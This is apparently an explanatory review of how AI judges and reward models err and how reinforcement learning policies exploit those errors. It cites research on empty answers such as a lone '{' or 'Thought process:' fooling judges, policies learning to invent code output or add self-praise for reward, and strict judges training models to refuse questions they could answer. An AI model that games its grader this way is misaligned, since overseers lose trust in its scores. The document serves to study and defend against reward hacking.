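Pombal and colleagues link self-preference to a judge's ability to recognise its own writing. Shared blind spots probably contribute too, since a model that misses a bug when writing a program may well miss it again when judging. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the influence of writing style by having judges score selections instead of generated text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection they were scoring, but labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score regardless of who had made it.

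### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge without a reference answer has to work out the right answer itself or rely on how convincing the response sounds. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) notes that a judge may not know enough about recent events, rare names and specialised fields. It proposes letting an uncertain judge search the web and, if it is still uncertain, pass the question to a person.

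A judge's errors do more harm than its average accuracy suggests, because the policy tends to fail on the same hard questions as the judge. Suppose a judge can solve 70% of questions, and it accepts 2% of wrong answers to those but 80% of wrong answers to the rest. If the policy's wrong answers are spread evenly across all questions, the judge's false positive rate is about 25%. If three quarters of the wrong answers are to questions the judge can't solve, the rate rises to about 60%.

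A judge can also know the answer and still give the wrong score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares AI judges with experts at grading human solutions to maths problems, includes two cases in which the judge identified the student's key error but still gave too many points.

A reference answer helps an AI judge a great deal, but it can also lead the judge to mark down correct answers that differ from it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without references tend to accept wrong answers, while judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers the references omit. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) shows correct answers being marked down on legal questions with official answers. The judge accepted only 3% of the answers that people marked wrong but rejected 15% of those they marked right, often because the answer was less specific than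 the official one.

### Empty answers that pass

A judge can accept a response that contains no answer, even when it is given a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed and the policy began producing only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge had been marking correct.

The team then tested ten such responses, including a single colon and a blank space, on five sets of maths and general questions. They gave each judge the question, the reference answer and the empty response, and asked whether the response matched the reference, to which the correct answer was always no.

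| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary answers (kappa) | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst combination of response and question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained as a judge | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with empty answers added | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

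Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary answers but accepted two thirds of the empty ones. A standard accuracy test would have missed this fault, because ordinary test answers are attempts at the question.

The larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one. It may have solved the question itself, found that its own solution matched the reference, and accepted the response without properly considering it. Consistent with this explanation, removing the question from the prompt cut the larger model's false positive rate from 88% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on broader reasoning questions. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts improved results on some question sets and worsened them on others.

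To fix this flaw, Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 judged answers from an earlier project and added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, such as a statement of what the solution would find. They labelled every added sentence incorrect and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The resulting judge accepted almost no empty answers and remained about as accurate on ordinary ones.

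Most of the improvement came from ordinary judge training, though. The same model trained on the original 160,000 examples already accepted only 1.1% of empty answers on average, and the extra examples mainly fixed its remaining weak spots. The test responses were not in the training set, but they were the same kind of response, so the result is weak evidence of how the judge would handle more elaborate tricks. The judges in the study also date from 2025 or earlier.

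### From 80% to 51.9%

Developers usually adjust a judge's prompt until its scores match some human scores. Wahi did this for a judge that rated software quality on a five-point scale. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge matched the human reviewers' scores exactly 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it matched the reference score on only 51.9% of all 54 directories.

The totals imply 12 matches out of 15 and 28 out of 54. If the 28 include the first 12, the judge matched 16 of the other 39 scores, or 41%. Wahi plausibly attributes the lower match rate to overfitting, in which a prompt works better on the examples used to tune it than on new ones.

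The small sample and a change in who labelled the cases could also have contributed to the fall from 80% to 51.9%. Twelve matches in 15 cases are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%. Senior engineers scored only those original 15 directories, and a model that Wahi had tuned to their scores labelled the other 39. The fall is therefore a good reason to be wary of small tuning sets, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the judge's agreement with people declined.

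Four rounds of rewriting the scoring rules, with tighter definitions and extra checks, left the match rate between 43% and 46%, no better than the original prompt. Having the judge write its reasons before its score, with the same rules, raised the rate from 42.6% to 51.9%. This gain is encouraging but hardly conclusive, because it amounts to five more directories in a single run.

Examples in a judge's prompt can bias its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied how many of the examples had the verdict "yes". Mostly "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy on a set of video questions by 26.8 points without improving the judge's agreement with people. Mostly "no" examples did not cause a comparable drop.

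A safer procedure is to set aside some human labels for checking the judge. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes tuning a judge's prompt on 540 labelled items and then checking it on another 108.

### What rubrics add

Scoring each criterion separately lets a developer see why an answer did well and can reduce some biases. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, judges favoured their own output much less when they checked criteria one by one than when they compared two answers directly. On health questions, though, self-preference still shifted some models' rubric scores by up to 10 points.

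Judges also make mistakes when applying the criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise in how leading models checked detailed rubrics for research and coding tasks. Checking several criteria at once saved money but reduced accuracy.

Writing a good rubric for every prompt takes expertise, so developers often have a model write them. A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 56.5% on RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 51.3% with one it had written itself.

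*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tests whether generated rubrics reward honesty when the evidence can't support the answer a user wants. One task asks for a single definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The supplied documents report no prevention trials and give no such probability, so an honest answer has to explain that the figure can't be derived. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", treating the absence of trials as proof of no effect. The judge applied the rubric as written, giving 100 out of 100 to an answer that asserted 0.0% and 36 to the honest answer.

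The full test works in four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as highly as possible.
3. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score that answer and an honest one.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the high-scoring attempt against a certificate, a list of what the evidence does and doesn't allow an answer to claim.

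The rubric fails if the attempt violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer. Rubrics from 11 models failed on between 8% (Claude Opus 5) and 26% (GPT-5.4-mini) of 150 tasks. The failure rate ranged from 36% to 98% on 45 hard tasks, but this range is not typical because at least two of three reference models had already failed on each of those tasks. Rubrics based on the certificates never failed on the same 45 tasks, which is unsurprising because the certificates also define failure.

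The exact failure rates are uncertain because they depend on which model does the final check. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept one set of rubrics, answers and scores fixed, the failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. An instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced failures, but the rates were still 22% to 49% for three leading models on the hard tasks. The results show that a careful judge can't make up for a rubric that rewards the wrong thing, but they don't give a failure rate for ordinary requests, because all of these tasks are unanswerable by design.

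### What judges do well

Judges do best when the task is narrow and the standard is clear. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 had the correct answers to Korean maths exam questions and only had to decide whether each response matched. It agreed with a rule-based check on 99.3% of about 70,000 responses. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a judge decided whether a model had mostly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. The judge's agreement with each of two people, measured by kappa, was 0.94, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.96.

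AI judges can grade essays more consistently than human experts do. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer that left out the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave it minimal credit for the omission, while another accepted the reasoning because the section was implicit. Three AI judges put the answer in the same scoring band.

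In *BenGER* (2026), which concerns German legal reasoning, human graders' scores for the same solution differed by 24 points on average. The AI judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the human average. But large errors in both directions could cancel out in that average, and some judges failed a stricter test of whether they could replace a randomly chosen grader. GPT-5.4-mini passed a version of the test on human-written solutions but failed it on solutions written by language models, the kind a judge scores in training.

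Judges are also cheap enough to use at the scale training requires. Norman and colleagues give April 2026 list prices of $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.15 for GPT-oss 120B. If each verdict requires 2,000 input tokens, the 96 verdicts needed to grade eight answers to a prompt on a twelve-item rubric cost about $0.96 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.03 with GPT-oss 120B. For 10,000 prompts, the input alone would cost about $9,600 or $290, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96% on JudgeBench, and GPT-oss 120B scored 85%. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* used Kimi K3 for its full experiment because Claude Opus 5, which agreed best with human labels, was too expensive.

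## What does training do with a grader's errors?

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a lenient judge that adds half a point to every answer has no effect on training. A grader's errors matter when they change which answers score higher than others. The damage therefore depends less on how often the grader errs than on whether its errors are random or reward something the policy can learn to repeat.

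### Random errors

Suppose a grader gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. FPR is its false positive rate, and FNR is its false negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. If its mistakes depend on nothing else about the answer, a right answer earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both:

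expected reward = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × c

The grader's false positive rate (FPR) adds the same amount to every answer's expected reward, so subtracting the group mean removes it. This leaves the gap in expected reward between right and wrong answers, J = 1 − FPR − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. For example, if a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap of 0.7 is smaller than a perfect grader's gap of 1, but right answers still earn more on average.

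In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) used a simplified model to work out how this gap affects GRPO. Right answers come to dominate the model's output when J is positive, and wrong answers do when J is negative. When J is zero, there is no systematic change. As long as J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't lower final accuracy. They found the same boundary when they corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python.

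Because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, false positives do more harm than false negatives on hard prompts. If only 10% of answers are right, a perfect grader puts the average advantage of right answers 3.3 above that of wrong ones. The judge in the example reduces this gap to 1.6. Swapping its two error rates leaves J unchanged but reduces the gap only to 1.9, because the higher error rate then applies to the right answers, which are fewer. Rad and colleagues' coding runs fit this pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the runs' final score at a J of 0.3 was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

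Some models tolerate a surprising amount of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached 72.0% on a set of competition problems after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was still 0.4. The formula doesn't predict this collapse, or the improvement that some models have shown on purely random rewards.

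*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes, more pessimistically, that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse policy. Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement partly to the KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues' main result leaves out. With the penalty, a weaker reward signal leaves the policy closer to where it began, however long training lasts. The noisy runs in *Noise-corrected GRPO* also had a fixed length and no clipping. They lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

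A developer who knows the error rates can solve the formula for c and use this corrected reward:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

On average, this equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but when J is small, the division magnifies the remaining noise. The correction must also be applied after GRPO's rescaling, which would otherwise cancel it. With real graders, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based checker and up to 6.7 points with reward models. These corrections assume that errors are random, and the review found no test of them against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

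### Errors the policy can repeat

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

A grader's random errors vary from one verdict to the next, so no way of writing reliably earns a higher score from them. Its bias depends on how the answer is written, so a judge might, for example, give extra credit to answers that praise themselves.

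Suppose eight answers to a prompt all deserve 0.5, but a judge adds 0.1 to two of them for self-praise. GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. Because GRPO rescales rewards, a bonus of 0.01 would produce the same advantages. The update makes self-praise more common in later answers, where the judge rewards it again. Random errors in the judge's scores largely cancel out over many updates, but this bias keeps making self-praise more likely.

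Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how a grader's errors affect training by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small models, which started at about 20% accuracy and could reach about 90% without the added errors.

| Planted error | What the policy learned to do | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
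| Random mistakes | Nothing specific | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo confused the language detector | Slower learning |
| Accepts numbers close to the right one | Give approximate answers | Stalled below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Open with "Certainly" and mostly still do the sum | Stalled below the normal level |
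| Accepts anything containing "python" | Write code and make up its output | Fell almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with the correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The "python" error did more harm because the policy could not run Python, so rewarding the word reinforced a method that produced wrong answers. With the "Certainly" error, the policy could write the rewarded word and still follow it with a correct calculation.

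Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-token phrases as triggers. The phrases that caused collapse tended to be common at the start of training and to appear in worse-than-average answers. Rare phrases linked to bad answers usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the trained policy's performance. One version accepted answers within a set distance above or below the correct number. Restricting this range to one side made the checker accept fewer wrong answers at the start of training but led to a worse policy, probably because it taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

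Some systematic errors give the policy nothing to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines gaps already present in a coding benchmark's tests. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out tests essentially unchanged, and that false positives did not grow over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys do more harm if they match the model's own mistakes. In another study they review, such keys lowered performance by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Only rechecking the keys helped; correcting for the error rate did not.

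A developer with an accurate but expensive checker could use it for only some of the training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using it on one step in ten prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on half the steps. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded word and learned to combine it with correct work.

### The overoptimisation curves

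Researchers first measured this problem carefully in reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller reward models. They then used a smaller model's scores to select answers or to train the model that wrote them, and tracked how the true reward changed.

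At first both scores rose. Later the smaller model's score kept rising while the true reward fell. The team measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers: true reward gained = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: true reward gained = d × (α − β × log d)

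The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gains 1.25 points at d = 2.5 and nothing at d = 5. Beyond d = 5, the chosen answers are worse than the original ones. The team chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

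Independent noise alone would not normally cause this decline. Suppose the measured score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Each extra point of measured score then brings half a point of true reward on average, so more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

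Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. In these experiments, the popular KL penalty only worked like stopping training early, since the true reward at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. The penalty can prevent damage if the developer knows roughly when to stop, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may be sensitive to training settings.

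Training the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows roughly as the logarithm itself. The returns from extra data therefore shrink rapidly. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from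 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

Their experiments covered that range and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth. The rule fitted well, even when random noise changed a third of the labels, but a plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost as well. The tests selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy, so the rule is best treated as a guide to how much optimisation the data can support.

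Ensembles, which combine several graders' scores, can also reduce overoptimisation. Like extra labelers, they help only with mistakes that the graders don't all share. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

The case for panels of AI judges is weaker. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of nine leading judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. More sophisticated ways of combining judges had mixed results, and the review found no test of them during reinforcement learning.

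### Which flaw will the policy find?

A developer who knows that a judge accepts empty answers, as Zhao and colleagues' judges did, still can't tell whether a policy will learn to produce them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tried to predict this before training. They multiplied how often the policy produces a pattern by how often the judge accepts it, and called the result the pattern's exposure. Exposure times the number of answers per training step is the expected number of rewards the pattern earns at each step.

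The team measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 kinds of non-answer on 471 maths problems. The non-answers included a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers.

The team planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning so that the policy would have something to exploit. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these shares across three starting policies to separate how often the policy produced a pattern from how often a judge accepted it. They then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each. They counted a pattern as exploited if the rate of wrong answers that used it and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two checks in a row.

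The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first. It includes six later runs in which the team planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions.

| Pattern predicted to come first | Correct in the 12 main runs | Correct in the 6 two-pattern runs |
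|---|---|---|
| Highest exposure | 12 | 6 |
| Highest false positive rate | 6 | 2 |
| Most frequent at the start | 2 | 4 |

In one of the two-pattern runs, the judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and "{" 69% of the time. The policy produced "{" in about 2.5% of answers and "Thought process:" in only 0.7%, so with 256 answers per step, the expected number of rewards per step was about 4.3 for "{" and 1.5 for "Thought process:". The policy exploited "{" first, at step 40. "Thought process:" overtook it soon afterwards, because once "{" filled most groups, only a pattern that the judge accepted more often could still gain. The expected number of rewards therefore predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but not necessarily which one dominates at the end.

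A judge's accuracy on normal answers again poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One judge classified 97.9% of the policy's normal answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. Yet on hard prompts, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate judge.

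### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred in the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard prompts, and none occurred in the 12 runs that combined them with easy prompts. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in about 17% of its attempts at the hard problems and 76% at the easy ones.

Take the judge that accepts "{" 63% of the time, and suppose it grades honest attempts correctly. While empty answers are still rare, the average reward in a group is close to the success rate of honest attempts. The expected advantage of an empty answer is its acceptance rate minus that average, divided by the standard deviation:

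- On hard prompts: (0.63 − 0.17) / 0.376, or about +1.2
- On easy prompts: (0.63 − 0.76) / 0.427, or about −0.3

Training therefore reinforces the empty answer "{" on hard prompts, where it earns more reward than trying, and discourages it on easy ones. In the actual runs, the judges vulnerable to exploitation initially accepted 61% to 67% of answers on easy prompts, so "{" would have earned about as much reward as trying there. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. Still, the arithmetic suggests that a judge needs the most scrutiny on problems the policy usually fails. Dropping those problems would make exploitation less likely but also remove much of what the policy has left to learn.

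Auditing exposure before training takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 sampled answers for each combination of starting policy and problem set, about 5% of the number generated in one training run. But an audit can only test the patterns on its list, and a larger policy may produce others. The planted patterns also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would normally expect. In three runs without planted patterns, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

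The team also tested blocking by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and the policy switched to another only 10 or 20 steps later. Blocking is useful against a known fault, but a developer should recalculate the exposure of the remaining patterns before relying on it.

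Retraining the judge is a broader fix, though it has the same limit. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained a judge to reject phrases that had fooled it. This cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses they had seen. A new search still found phrases that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

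### Rubrics under training pressure

When a judge scores answers against a rubric, the policy can improve its score with answers that look like serious attempts, so it rarely needs to output a lone "{". In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the judge's verdicts.

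Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria the policy had just begun to get credit for. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With the weaker judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Before training, the weaker judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. That figure isn't directly comparable with the training measure, which counts only new credits. Even so, a modest error rate across all criteria can account for much of what the policy appears to learn.

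The judges' most common mistake was giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. They also credited claims an answer only implied and accepted related ideas in place of the required ones. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes about one seventh as often.

With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had peaked, so it couldn't be used to tell when the policy had stopped improving. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal in the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Developers could use this difference instead of a panel to decide when to stop training,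 although the team ran each setup only once.

Wang and colleagues tested which biases a policy finds first by adding one bias at a time to a judge's scores. They added 0.5 to the normal score when an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. They tested four features on each of two datasets, one of health questions and one of instruction-following tasks. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The researchers suspect that in the other two runs it produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

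Within each dataset, the policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. This pattern rests on only six observations, but it fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that training can spread a trigger along with correct work. A planted bias could also harm performance. On a health benchmark, training raised the original model's score of 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus.

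Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the point where exploitation begins, without access to the separate bias scores. Its best version found the start in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed it in three. Developers can use the agent to decide when to intervene, but it does not repair the reward.

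Even with the stronger judge, training did not guarantee better answers. After Mahmoud and colleagues used that judge to train a model on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

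The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. A policy can score well on such a rubric by adding facts, warnings and headings, even if some of the facts are wrong. The evidence is correlational, and the quality ratings came from AI judges with their own biases. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding criteria that penalise specific faults and updating rubrics as the policy changes, but they did not test these fixes.

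## Which errors spread to questions the grader never saw?

A grader scores answers only to the training prompts, but people will ask the finished model other questions. If a judge wrongly accepts "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the model might learn that false fact and perhaps also a broader habit, such as naming the largest city whenever it is asked for a capital. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined what carries over to new questions in 814 training runs that taught small models to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know".

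### Answer or abstain

The policies were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run trained a policy with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 short factual questions from one of three public datasets, then tested it on about 750 others. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. With an accurate grader, answering therefore earns a higher average reward than "I don't know" only when the policy is right more than half the time.

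Suppose we ask the policy for the capital of the Roman Empire, and in eight samples it answers "Rome" seven times and "I don't know" once. If the grader accepts "Rome", GRPO gives "I don't know" an advantage of −2.65. If the grader wrongly rejects "Rome", the advantage is +2.65, so the update reinforces "I don't know" as strongly as it should have discouraged it.

Yue and Vance compared several kinds of grader:

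- an answer key
- five open AI judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which saw only the question and the answer
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, also without reference answers
- one of the small judges, a Qwen model, with the reference answer in its prompt
- the policy's own majority vote, taken before training
- artificial graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand

The small judges gave each answer a probability of being correct. When the Qwen judge accepted every answer it rated above 50%, it accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers had to raise the threshold to teach the policies to abstain. Each judge accepted only about 35% of answers at the strictest setting, and at a milder setting it accepted as many answers as the answer key marked correct.

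Even a well-informed judge rejects right answers if it is too strict. On PopQA, one of the three datasets, 83% of the untrained Llama model's answers were right. A judge that accepts only 35% of all answers must therefore reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or 58%, of the right ones, and its errors determine which ones it rejects.

### Verdicts on single answers

One artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula that scrambled the text of the question and answer so that no policy could find a pattern. After policies were trained with this grader, it accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to training questions, because they had memorised which wrong answers it rewarded. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, as expected by chance. Real judges produced nearly the same result. A judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained more often than other judges did,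 by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones.

Correct verdicts hardly carried over either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with its untrained version, which sampled 32 answers to every question and abstained where they agreed least, as often as the trained policy did. On a 100-point scale of true reward, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than their untrained versions. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points higher and those trained with the judge that saw reference answers scored 1.0 higher, but neither of these gains was statistically distinguishable from zero.

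Training corrected some answers to new questions, even when the grader was the policy's own vote, which contains no outside knowledge. Training with better-informed graders corrected only about one more answer per hundred questions. A reward can only select among answers the policy already produces, and rewarding "Vienna" on one question doesn't teach the policy the capital of Mongolia. Training did make the policy faster at estimating its own uncertainty, which took one attempt instead of 32.

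### Twelve verdicts on former states

The judges' errors did spread when they affected a recognisable category of question. Yue and Vance wrote a test asking for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, the Llama model knew 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, including those of the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam. It still answered 99% of the present-day questions.

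The 750 training questions included just 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama had answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. The strict setting accepted only answers that the judge rated more than 98% likely to be correct, which excluded some it rated very likely. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic.

To check that these verdicts caused the refusals, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed list of its verdicts at the milder setting and changed only the twelve verdicts in question. Over three runs each, Llama refused an average of 5% of the unseen former-state capitals it knew when all twelve answers were accepted (range 0–13%), and 90% when they were rejected (79–100%). On ordinary test questions, the policies abstained 8% of the time after training with the answers accepted and 6% with them rejected.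 Their average rewards differed by less than three points, so the usual measurements would have shown little sign that a category was missing.

A similar experiment with another judge's verdicts, this time at the strict setting, showed how few rejections it takes:

| Rejected answers among the twelve | Capitals Llama refused | Capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
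| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each average comes from two runs. One Llama run refused 54% of the capitals even with no rejections among the twelve, so the grader's overall strictness also matters.

The policies exaggerated the judges' errors. At the strict setting, the judge based on OLMo, another open model, would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with this judge refused 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones. It came close to following a rule of refusing questions about former states, and refused even most of those where the judge would have accepted Llama's answer.

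Training had changed whether the models answered much more than whether they could produce the right answer. When the researchers blocked "I don't know" and its variants, Llama correctly named 95% of the capitals of former states that it had refused to name after training with four strict judges, and Qwen 90%.

The damage extended beyond former states. On new PopQA questions asking which country a place is in, Llama policies trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of those the untrained model had answered confidently and correctly. The refusal rate was 42% after training with equally strict graders that rejected right answers at random, and 3% after training with the answer key. At the milder setting, however, the judges did no more damage to this category than random rejections did.

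### Five judges, one blind spot

Policies trained with a majority vote of five judges, at the strict setting, still refused most of the former-state capitals they had known (85% for Qwen and 95% for Llama). The panel rejected 10 or 11 of the twelve training answers. It was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the members shared too many errors. When one judge rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A looser panel would have rejected only two to four of the twelve training answers, so panels may help at milder settings, but Yue and Vance did not train policies with a looser panel.

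An answer key can do similar damage. On NQ-open, another of the datasets, the key accepted only certain wordings and rejected 37–39% of right answers. These errors occurred across all kinds of question, and the policies learned to refuse in general. Four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. With the refusal blocked, these runs got only 4% of questions right, compared with 26% before training.

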